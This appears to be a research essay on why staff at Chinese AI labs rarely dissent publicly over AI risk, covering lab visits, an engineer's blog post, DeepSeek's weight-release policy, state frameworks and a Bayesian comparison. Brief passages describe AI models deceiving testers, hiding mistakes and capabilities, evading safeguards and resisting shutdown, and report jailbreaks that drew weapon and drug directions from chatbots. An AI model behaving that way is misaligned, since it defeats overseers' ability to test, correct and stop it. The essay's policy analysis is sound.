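Hearing no worry from staff would be strong evidence that worry is rare if half of worried staff would admit it, but almost no evidence if only one in twenty would. These fractions are invented, and the actual visitors reported hearing little worry rather than none, but the example shows why staff candour matters more here than the number of labs visited.

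Some details of the tour suggest people were fairly candid. Lingua Sinica reports that researchers at several labs said openly that they focused on the immediate safety problems of current models, and the agent developer's remark about hacking websites was equally frank. The Moonshot technicians did not give a diplomatic answer either. Someone repeating the official view would have called safety research important, because preventing loss of control had been an official principle of the regulator's safety framework since September 2025. People also made embarrassing remarks on other subjects. One founder told Wang that companies had to buy Huawei chips but his own company did not use them.

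Wang was suspicious of the modest answers. She noticed that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had publicly said they were building towards AGI, yet researchers at the labs said only that they wanted AI to replace them. She called this "the wisdom of what not to say". She thought the safest future to describe to Westerners who might write anything down was one in which AI made the speaker redundant and served the state's plans. She also found some labs relaxed and open and others much more guarded.

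It is hard to know how much weight to give Wang's reading. Several people using the same phrase could be following an unspoken rule, or repeating a joke that had gone round a small industry. Predicting mass unemployment is also not an especially safe answer in China. But Wang probably noticed evasions that other visitors missed. And an engineer can discuss a misbehaving agent without suggesting that her company should stop building it, so staff who are frank about practical faults may still be guarded about catastrophe.

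Lambert first attributed the researchers' unwillingness to discuss wider questions to extreme humility and a reluctance to comment on matters they were not informed about. On 7 May he corrected the Interconnects essay to say that humility could play a part, but that the unwillingness also came from the system in which they had grown up and succeeded, where "debates and opinions on how society should be structured and changed are not encouraged".

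His correction could mean that researchers were hiding their views, but it fits equally well with the possibility that people who grow up without such debates may never have formed a view. Kevin Xu gives another reason they might not have. He argues in Interconnected that rank-and-file researchers in China have few ways to influence AI policy, so they see no point in spending time and energy on it. On this account, the confusion Lambert met was genuine, but it did not reflect a considered judgement that AI is safe.

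Kuran thought that concealing opinions could eventually produce this kind of indifference. People who are afraid to express an opinion also withhold the facts and arguments behind it. Their younger colleagues never hear the case for it, and after some years the idea hardly occurs to them. Many of the researchers on the tour were in their mid-twenties, so their lack of alarm could be sincere and still result partly from older people's caution.

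Most plausibly, many of the staff the visitors met had not thought much about catastrophe, and a smaller number had thought about it but chose not to say so. We can't tell from the visits how small that number was. Measuring it would require a method that protects individual answers, such as a list experiment.

People who hold a view only because they have never heard an argument can also change their minds quickly once they hear it. Since the tour, Chinese outlets have reported the American resignations in detail. According to jacquesthibs, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A researcher who was puzzled by Lambert's questions in April has probably since come across the same questions in Chinese.

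## The view that the state, not the company, decides what AI is for

A worried engineer at DeepSeek who fears no punishment may still stay silent because she believes the state decides what AI is for and her job is to make it work. Similarly, someone who designs bridges may have opinions about road tolls but probably wouldn't resign over them, because the government sets the tolls.

Anonymity or a lawyer's support might persuade a frightened engineer to speak, but neither would matter to one who thinks the subject lies outside her job. The scarcity of anonymous warnings from Chinese labs therefore fits this view somewhat better than it fits fear, though it fits a lack of worry just as well.

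### Wang's argument

Afra Wang set out this view in *Mandate of AI* in May 2026. She accepted Lambert's account of the researchers they met, but she thought that attributing their lack of wider opinions to an engineering temperament relied on a cultural stereotype. She argued that people in any society decide who gets to define the future long before they decide who builds it.

In Silicon Valley, the industry and especially its richest leaders claim the right to decide what AI is for. These leaders believe their technology may bring paradise or catastrophe, and they feel entitled to tell everyone else so. Wang attributes this to a vibrant civil society, enormous amounts of capital and the leaders' certainty that they are the protagonists of history. A resignation like Coxon's makes sense there, because someone who believes that his lab is deciding humanity's future has a strong reason to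 warn the public when he thinks it is deciding badly.

Wang writes that in China the state defines the future and the AI industry is one of its tools: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." An implicit social contract determines what a technology company should do and think about, and what it should leave alone. The state and the academic institutions it funds and endorses take on the hardest questions, about AI's effects on jobs, inequality and human meaning.

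Her evidence is mostly what researchers told a group of foreign visitors, and because the contract is unwritten, nobody can check its terms. She also suspected that some of the researchers' modest answers were guarded, so even in her account it is hard to tell deference from caution.

### Targets and plans

Official documents support part of her argument. The "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to Huanqiu. On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025) published targets for it in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Besides the 70% target for 2027, the State Council called for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" stage by 2035. Local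 governments then adopt these goals. Chongqing's municipal government (2026), in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*, set the same 90% target for the city and added one for the size of the local AI industry.

The State Council also divided up the difficult questions much as Wang describes. It asked researchers in philosophy and the social sciences to study how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms. It called for better assessment of employment risks and for steering innovation towards areas that create jobs. It encouraged businesses mainly to build AI into their strategy, organisation and operations.

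The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March 2026. According to its opening paragraph in Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the plan is meant to explain the state's strategic intent, set government priorities, and guide and regulate the conduct of "social actors", a term that covers companies. Its table of contents lists separate chapters on employment and income distribution.

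But these plans cover nearly everything, from housing to national defence, and other governments also deal with unemployment and inequality. AI lab staff in San Francisco do not take the existence of a Department of Labor to mean that job losses are outside their concern. The documents are good evidence that the Chinese state claims these questions as its own, but much weaker evidence that lab staff accept that claim.

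### State money in DeepSeek

Wang's most striking example was DeepSeek's first outside funding, which she wrote was led by the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund created to finance chipmaking. Dagens PS's *Kinas statsfond tar täten i DeepSeek-runda värd 414 miljarder* relayed a Financial Times report that also named this fund as the lead investor. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) named another state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, as the leader, with the chip fund also involved.

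According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, the national AI fund invested about $150 million in the deal that closed in June, far less than it had once planned. That is around 2% of the money raised. Liang Wenfeng put in about $3 billion himself and kept control, because most outside investors had to invest through a partnership he manages. The article does not mention the chip fund.

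The state did get special terms. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, citing Reuters, reports that the AI fund alone has voting rights and alone may sell its stake within five years. The state's influence may have grown since then. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, partly from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

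Still, DeepSeek's central aim seems to be Liang's own. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers had a different goal, which was to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). If Chan is right, a DeepSeek engineer who objected to building AGI would be objecting to a choice that Liang had made and could change.

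### The moral case for speed

National development also gives staff a reason to think working faster is right. The State Council calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries use it. In July, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity" (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). According to Xinhua Daily's digest, the premier's March 2026 work report listed Chinese models' lead in open source among the year's achievements, along with a new aircraft carrier and a space probe.

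An engineer at a lab that publishes its weights could reason that powerful AI is coming whatever she does, and that if a few American companies own the best of it, they can charge what they like and refuse customers they dislike. A free model of nearly the same quality would limit that power and reach people who could never have paid. She could conclude that narrowing the gap by even a month does some good, and that a slowdown that kept the Americans ahead would hurt the people she wants to help.

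This argument assumes that whoever builds advanced AI will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters little whether the builder is Anthropic or DeepSeek, and open weights add to the danger because a developer can't recall them. The argument also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. They have a commercial reason to do so, since NDTV Profit points out that DeepSeek and its peers have built their following on open-weight models. But ByteDance's best models are already closed, and the export controls the Commerce Ministry proposed in October would cover the weights of sufficiently capable models.

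### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, made this case in personal terms on his WeChat blog on 14 September 2026, in a post whose title means "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". He joined the company in April 2025 and writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏* (2026) reprints the Chinese text.

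He begins with the release of DeepSeek's V4.1, for which he had just written one of the most important kernels. Within a year, he writes, AI went from looking things up for him to optimising kernels independently, and in another six to twelve months it will probably match or surpass him. He wonders whether it will be able to improve itself within a few years. Better kernels let DeepSeek train its models faster, so by improving them he speeds up his own replacement.

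He says he carries on partly because the work is as much fun as a computer game and he is proud of beating the chip makers' own kernels. More importantly, he thinks stopping would be pointless, because even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would keep improving and finish him off anyway. He writes that people have never hesitated to destroy themselves, and that since everyone is so determined to do it, he has to join "this cruel arms race". He doesn't expect to lose his job, but he does expect to give up a craft he loves and direct AI agents instead, like a skilled knitter who has to start using a machine.

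He also worries that students will let AI do their assignments and never learn engineering, and that bad engineers with AI will fill the world's systems with hidden faults. He asks whether power will matter more than technology or intelligence. He says these questions are perhaps for the times to answer.

He ends by saying that society may move towards communism, in which everyone lives better, or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources. In that world, people would need the best AI to rise socially, but only those who had already risen could get it. He believes the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it that way, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI. He compares that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he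 admits he is exaggerating a little. He chose DeepSeek, and has stayed, because he thinks its open models might pull the world back somewhat from the *Cyberpunk* future.

An ordinary employee of a Chinese lab has spoken publicly about AI risk, but his concern was American firms. He sees one company's control of AGI as the danger and his employer as part of the remedy. That is not safety dissent, although the passage about an arms race comes close, because he describes his own work as part of something destructive that he can't stop. However, he expects to lose his craft, and he fears for social mobility rather than human survival.

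Liu Shengyu, writing for Chinese readers, mourned the prospect of being replaced, while the researchers who talked to visitors in the spring were cheerful about it.

The post drew more than 100,000 reads and reached the top of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The next day he wrote that he had meant to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, not to express anxiety about unemployment or set DeepSeek against Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that the post was still online on 18 September, that DeepSeek had not asked him to remove it, and that state-owned Yicai and other outlets covered it sympathetically.

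A named engineer could evidently write bleakly about AI without visible punishment. But his criticism of Anthropic matched official attitudes, so we can infer little from his experience about what would happen to someone who criticised DeepSeek. Still, in ChinaTalk's translation he breaks off his description of communism because he worries that it won't clear the censors. Wallstreetcn's copy omits this aside and replaces one character in each of the words for "Hitler" and "atomic bomb" with an asterisk, probably to get past keyword filters. He seems to have worried about political vocabulary rather than the subject of AI risk.

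### How Chinese commentators read the calls to slow down

Amodei had called for a slower pace two days before the post appeared, and other American executives soon agreed with him. The state-run Global Times makes the Chinese case against these calls in detail in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Its reporters concluded that the executives wanted to keep their market dominance. They pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. One analyst told them the leaders wanted "to embed their advantage into the industry's rules". Another said that testing and audit requirements would burden smaller rivals more than established companies. The newspaper also objected that Amodei's essay called a Chinese lead in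 AI a grave danger and supported continued controls on chip exports to China.

That last objection is the hardest to answer, because a Chinese engineer could reasonably doubt an appeal for joint restraint from someone who also wants to restrict her access to chips. The point about Anthropic's spending is weaker. A company that believes it can't slow down alone would keep buying computing power until its rivals agreed to stop, whether or not its fears were sincere.

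DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a Chinese technology column, argues for speed more bluntly, saying that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for the chaser. It also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever stops first tends to lose the most. These two claims lead to different conclusions. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather slow down together than race, but neither can trust the other to do it. An enforceable agreement would help both, and the July letter called for the tools to make one. But if a joint slowdown would leave the chaser permanently behind, the chaser may prefer racing to even a perfectly enforceable agreement.

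How dangerous the race is determines which of these descriptions fits it. An engineer who thinks catastrophe is likely should want the agreement even if it keeps her lab in second place, but one who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will mostly notice that disadvantage.

The Chinese text of Liu Shengyu's post never mentions the calls to slow down, though DoNews and NDTV Profit both present it as a rejection of them. His remark that other companies would carry on if he stopped is close to the July letter's own premise, that competition prevents anyone from slowing down alone. Liu went back to work, while the letter's American signatories asked their government for a way out of the competition.

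### National purpose and dissent

Appeals to national purpose are not enough to keep staff quiet, since American labs make them too and their staff still dissent. Coxon's warning, Chughtai's resignation and Amodei's essay on the danger of a Chinese lead all came within about two weeks of each other. National purpose can even provoke dissent, as when Turner left Google DeepMind over its work for the Pentagon.

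Wang could reply that the AI race in America is largely an idea companies sell to Washington. She writes that Silicon Valley learned long ago that this was a quick way to get what it wanted. Employees can dispute their own chief executive's sales pitch more easily than a goal the state has set for the whole country.

Wang also reports that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all", and that almost no one in the labs thinks their labs are nearly equal to Silicon Valley's. If so, a patriotic wish to beat the United States can't explain much of their silence. Liu Shengyu's talk of an arms race and an atomic bomb fits poorly with her account, but she visited in the spring, and opinion may have changed since. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese technologists long felt they shared their American counterparts' ideals, and have reacted angrily to discovering that some Americans see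 themselves as fighting a new Cold War. The comments under Liu's post overwhelmingly supported him, though people who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of lab staff.

The post also counts against Wang's claim about who may discuss what. She assigns questions about jobs, inequality and the loss of meaningful work to the state, but he wrote about all of them. In Wuzhen, Chen Deli had also discussed job losses. At least some staff evidently feel free to have opinions on these subjects.

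Liu Shengyu did not ask anyone to change anything. So a weaker version of Wang's argument could still be right, that staff may worry about the future in public but do not think it is their place to make demands about it. This would explain fairly well why they have not protested against their employers. If the state sets the direction, an engineer has little reason to blame DeepSeek for following it, and foreign companies are a more natural target.

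This view does not explain the missing letters nearly as well. The signatories of the July letter also looked to a government, so they wrote to one. An engineer in Hangzhou who believes that Beijing decides what AI is for has a reason to write to Beijing. We need a further explanation for why no group of staff is known to have done so publicly. Staff may think that ordinary researchers have no influence on policy, as Kevin Xu suggested, or know that censors dislike joint appeals, or prefer to reach officials through people who already advise them.

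## The view that concern travels through academic, company and state channels

A worried engineer at a Chinese lab might expect a private conversation with her former professor to achieve more than a public letter. Some of the country's most eminent computer scientists warn openly that AI could destroy humanity, and several of them advise the government. Companies have signed safety pledges, and DeepSeek now has a committee that can stop it from publishing a model's weights. If people inside the labs raise much of their concern through these channels, we can infer little about that concern from the lack of public dissent. Professors and executives clearly use the channels, but it is much less clear that ordinary staff do.

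### From a lab to the leadership

The most prominent of the worried scientists is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2024 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Few of the American resignation posts were blunter. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise that summer.

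Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI, and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. He later became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries try to agree on the evidence about AI's risks.

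Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have written a series of joint statements on existential risk. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The proposal went further than the American letter of July 2026 and came more than two years earlier.

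Suppose our engineer is a doctoral student at Tsinghua and an intern at Zhipu. She notices that a model hides its mistakes during testing, and tells her supervisor. He mentions it to Xue, who includes it in his advice to the State Council, and officials then tell the regulator to ask the labs about it. The connections needed for this exist. Zhipu began at Tsinghua, and Yao's undergraduate programme has supplied several leading AI start-ups. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main ways policy ideas reach China's leaders.

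Scientists' concern may already have reached the Party leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, held only its second joint study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi used similar language in Shanghai in July 2026. Singer and colleagues think the scientists may have influenced the leadership, but the language could also have come from security officials. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* endorses a warning by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that when Xi talks about losing control of AI, he means more than an AI going rogue.

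The first step, from the engineer to the professor, is the least certain. No published account describes a worry that began with a lab employee and reached an official in this way. According to Singer and colleagues, the professors grew concerned mainly through their own research and their contact with foreign scientists. The professors would therefore probably have given much the same warnings even if no lab employee had confided in them.

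### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The professors' most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risk in the late 2010s. In May 2023, some Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain controversially invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced the first safety institutes.

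At a Beijing conference in June 2024, some Chinese experts responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. In July the Party leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years, though it did not say which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes and competed for the national role. The association, which appeared in Paris in February 2025, brought existing institutions together, so the government did not have to choose between them.

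Within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, a few well-connected people had turned a foreign idea into a government-supported Chinese institution without organising a petition or accusing any company. An engineer who wanted results might well conclude that this method works better in China than resigning publicly.

But the association itself can't do much about what happens inside a lab. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. It did not test models, although some of its members did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported it mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

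All its members are universities, government-backed research centres or research groups under the industry ministry. None is a frontier company, so an engineer at Moonshot has no colleague there who could put her concern on the agenda.

### What the September 2026 framework says

The state also publishes a list of AI dangers, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote version 3.0 under the supervision of the CAC and published it on 14 September 2026, according to the news site Arab 48. The framework warns that models might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers and conceal their capabilities. It also warns that an agent with access to networks and files could take real actions outside its intended limits if developers monitor or isolate it poorly. According to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno,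 version 3.0 was the first to warn that the most powerful models might resist being shut down.

An American safety researcher would recognise all of these worries. Our engineer could now raise them at work by quoting a government document, which is probably safer and more persuasive than quoting Coxon.

It is less clear that her manager would have to act on them. The American research firm SemiAnalysis says the framework creates no mandatory duties for more capable models, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess how dangerous a frontier model is or to publish the result.

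Officials could still intervene without such a rule. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, and evidently did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. If staff warned the authorities about any of these models, the warning did not prevent its release. Officials may have considered such a warning carefully and disagreed with it.

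### Company pledges

Companies can act on a safety concern more directly, because they decide what to train and release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks that would say how much risk was too much and what they would do when a model approached that point. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined at the Paris summit in February 2025. (Zhang Peng's later signature on the superintelligence statement was at least consistent with this earlier pledge.)

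Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax quickly kept its promise to publish a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and none is Chinese. Twenty companies had signed the promise by then, so several signatories from other countries are also missing from the list.

Far more Chinese companies signed a domestic version in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body that the industry ministry guides, collected seventeen signatures, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Singer and colleagues see this as a good example of an international idea spreading because a Chinese institution had adopted it. But the companies' signatures don't show whether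 their engineers had asked for the pledge or even knew of it.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek went much further on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses each model separately in each area, and treats publishing weights separately from offering access through its website or programming interface, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It separates the two because a company can monitor and block the users of its own service, but loses most of that control once people can run the model themselves. If DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, it therefore tests the model without the safeguards that protect its online service.

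Each model then falls into one of three levels:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek compares the risk with its red lines, applies strict safeguards and obtains its ethics committee's approval |
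| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As for L2, and the analysis must also document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek should also consider releasing the model in stages, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng, another Chinese outlet. DeepSeek might still offer a model online without releasing the weights.

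This is a serious commitment on paper for a company whose reputation rests on open models. It also shows that someone at DeepSeek has thought carefully about how AI could go wrong. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. The policy's definition of loss of control includes people becoming unable to modify a model or shut it down, which is close to what Fangcun had tested on a DeepSeek model in October.

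However, the levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that equals the best American systems at hacking. It would be at L3, and DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights unless it could document a safety margin. If Moonshot then published the weights of a model even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without having become any safer. This makes some sense, since criminals who can already download the stronger model gain little from the weaker one. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for the rest.

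Outsiders also can't check the most important judgement, because DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on safety experts' judgement and emerging international discussion. Yicai noted that it was unclear whether AI companies would keep such promises when they conflicted with commercial interests.

Regulators may have influenced the policy more than worried staff did. Its four areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The code also uses the term "systemic risk" and calls for developers to publish summaries of their risk frameworks. DeepSeek may have written its policy partly to keep access to European customers. This doesn't make the policy insincere, but it is weaker evidence that concern rose from engineers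 to management.

### Do ordinary staff use these routes?

Approved channels can explain the lack of public dissent only if some of the people using them are lab employees who might otherwise have spoken out. Employees appear to take part in safety work, but there is very little evidence that they use it to raise objections.

DeepSeek's ethics committee is the best candidate for such a channel. According to Yicai, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, and draws on the safety and model teams, management, law, policy, product and operations. It must approve any release of weights at L2 or above. An engineer on the committee who thought a model too dangerous could say so before its release, which most American signatories of the July letter cannot do.

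But DeepSeek's management presumably chooses the committee's members, and few people can serve. If all seven Chinese developers had a seven-member committee, 49 of the 5,000 people assumed to work on models would have a seat, or about 1%. Neither Yicai nor TechNode mentions a way for other employees to send the committee an objection. National rules on ethics reviews, in force since December 2023, require such committees to have at least seven members, so DeepSeek may have set up its committee at least partly to comply.

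Lab staff evidently also help to write standards. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are among the listed drafters of a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English. Someone at each company presumably read drafts and suggested changes, but that person could have been a worried engineer, a lawyer or a government relations manager. Chinese rules on generative AI have also largely dealt with politically sensitive content, so taking part in drafting is not good evidence of worry about catastrophe.

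Technical papers offer a third opportunity. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a statistic from deep in DeepSeek's papers showing that users could get past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers had published a result that embarrassed their employer, presumably with its permission. This result and the later DeepSeek paper that called agents "untrustworthy" suggest that staff can report faults in print if they present them as engineering problems. Neither paper objected to building the models.

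Singer and colleagues identify two Chinese participants in the international dialogues, Yao and Xue, both professors. Zhang Ya-Qin worked in the industry, but he joined these efforts after leaving Baidu. None of the sources on the dialogues or the association describes an ordinary employee of a frontier lab using either to raise a concern about that lab.

This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because objections inside a company rarely become public anywhere. Outsiders know about Turner's internal campaign at Google DeepMind because he resigned and wrote about it. They might never have heard of it if he had won, or had lost and stayed. A Chinese engineer who persuaded her managers to delay a release would have even less reason to publicise it, since she might need their goodwill next time.

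Such an engineer might also have influenced some company decisions. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. Someone at each company had to propose this, argue for it and do the work, and that could have been a worried member of the model team. But the companies also had good reasons of their own, because officials in China and customers abroad would both object to a free hacking tool.

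### How much reaches the public

If safety concerns were changing decisions at Chinese labs, we might expect the labs to publish more of their safety tests. SemiAnalysis looked for such results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, only nine models (1.1%) had a published result at or before launch, and 31 (3.6%) had one at all. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

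The method probably makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. Arab 48 reports that the researchers did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, and that they counted 116 research models alongside 741 intended for products. If every main model came in eight versions, there would be about 107 main models, and up to 29% of them could have a published result. But no more than 8% would have had one at launch, when it would have been most useful to anyone deciding whether to run the model.

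The report has no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are. According to the report, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests of its cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The Future of Life Institute failed DeepSeek on safety in its July 2026 index, but it also failed xAI and Mistral.

SemiAnalysis measured what companies publish, and some evidently test more than they disclose. In September 2025 an unnamed source said that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, say that companies keep information about risks confidential because Beijing is cautious.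 When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model that December, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have done them privately, but outsiders could not know.

This secrecy shows that serious safety work can go on in a Chinese lab without leaving a public trace, which supports the view that concern takes approved routes. But it also weakens that view, because supporters can point to very little of the work they believe is happening.

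The China Media Project, the research group behind Lingua Sinica, thinks foreigners have given China too much credit. Its article responded to a *Nature* opinion piece arguing that China led the world in AI governance and that other countries should join its efforts. The group tried to get dangerous instructions from Chinese chatbots. In about five minutes, DeepSeek's R1 gave it accurate directions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. A trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier also worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When the group tried one of the same prompts on OpenAI's models, OpenAI closed the group's accounts.

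These were informal tests of two models in 2025, and weak safeguards could result from a lack of money or skill as well as a lack of concern. Still, the tests show that official statements don't reliably predict how a company's products will behave. A Shanghai professor's warning is just as unreliable as evidence of what engineers in Hangzhou think.

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, is more hopeful. In its 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China, it found that the country's output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled within a year. Such papers train people who may later work at the labs and give worried engineers methods their employers can use, though they don't make a chatbot safer by themselves. Concordia and the China Media Project could both be right, because university research can grow quickly while safeguards on commercial models stay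 weak. But because universities and state-backed laboratories do much of the research Concordia counted, it shows that many people in China take the danger seriously without showing that many of them work at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### What an approved route leaves out

An approved channel can sometimes change a decision more effectively than a public protest. Google kept its Pentagon contract despite Turner's resignation, whereas DeepSeek's committee can, at least on paper, block a release. But the public is much less likely to learn through approved channels than through protest which company is doing something dangerous.

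Yao's remarks are about what "we" have created, and the new framework covers what models in general might do. Neither contains an accusation against a lab, whereas Coxon and Hubinger made specific public statements that people could use to criticize Anthropic.

Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 are a partial exception because Fangcun named the developer. But Fangcun tested a finished model from outside the company. Only an employee could have reported that a lab had seen the same behaviour before release and ignored it, or that a closed model at ByteDance had done something worse.

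Concern expressed through approved channels also does less to reassure people abroad, such as Jeff Klingner of Google, who hoped for signs that people in China shared his fears. Yao's speeches are one such sign, but Yao is a professor at Tsinghua, and an American engineer can't learn from them whether engineers at Moonshot would support a slowdown.

Having an approved channel for raising concerns does not usually stop people from going public. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have better internal channels than the Chinese labs have disclosed, and some also advise officials. Employees of these companies have still signed letters and resigned in public, often after first raising their concerns internally, as Turner did.

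The view therefore needs a further reason why Chinese staff would stop at the internal route. The most plausible reason is that they would lose access to that route if they went public. A professor who advises the State Council depends on officials' trust, and may become wary of a student who has just attacked a national champion on WeChat. Her managers may stop inviting her to meetings about what to release. She might lose the only channel that had ever worked for her, so if she thinks it works even slightly, she has good reason to keep quiet in public.

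## Cases and tests that could separate the explanations

The silence of Chinese lab staff doesn't show which of the five explanations is right, because all five predict it. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of silence if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Since silence is likely under all five, the probabilities change little.

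The percentages below are invented. For simplicity, we assume that only one explanation is true and start each at 20%. In this example, we first observe the silence, and then an anonymous survey finds that at least a fifth of lab staff are seriously worried about catastrophe.

| Explanation | Chance of silence | Probability after the silence | Chance of that survey result | Probability after the survey |
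|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | 95% | 21% | 60% | 30% |
| Careers and missing support | 90% | 19% | 60% | 29% |
| No expectation of catastrophe | 97% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| The state decides what AI is for | 92% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Approved channels | 88% | 19% | 50% | 23% |

The silence changes the probability of each explanation by at most one percentage point. The survey nearly rules out one explanation but leaves fear and careers almost equally likely, because both are compatible with widespread worry. Different starting numbers would change these results, but the silence would matter much only to someone who thought one of the explanations made it surprising. Silence at a single small lab is even less informative, because even at American rates of dissent we would often expect no dissenters there.

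We therefore need observations on which the explanations disagree:

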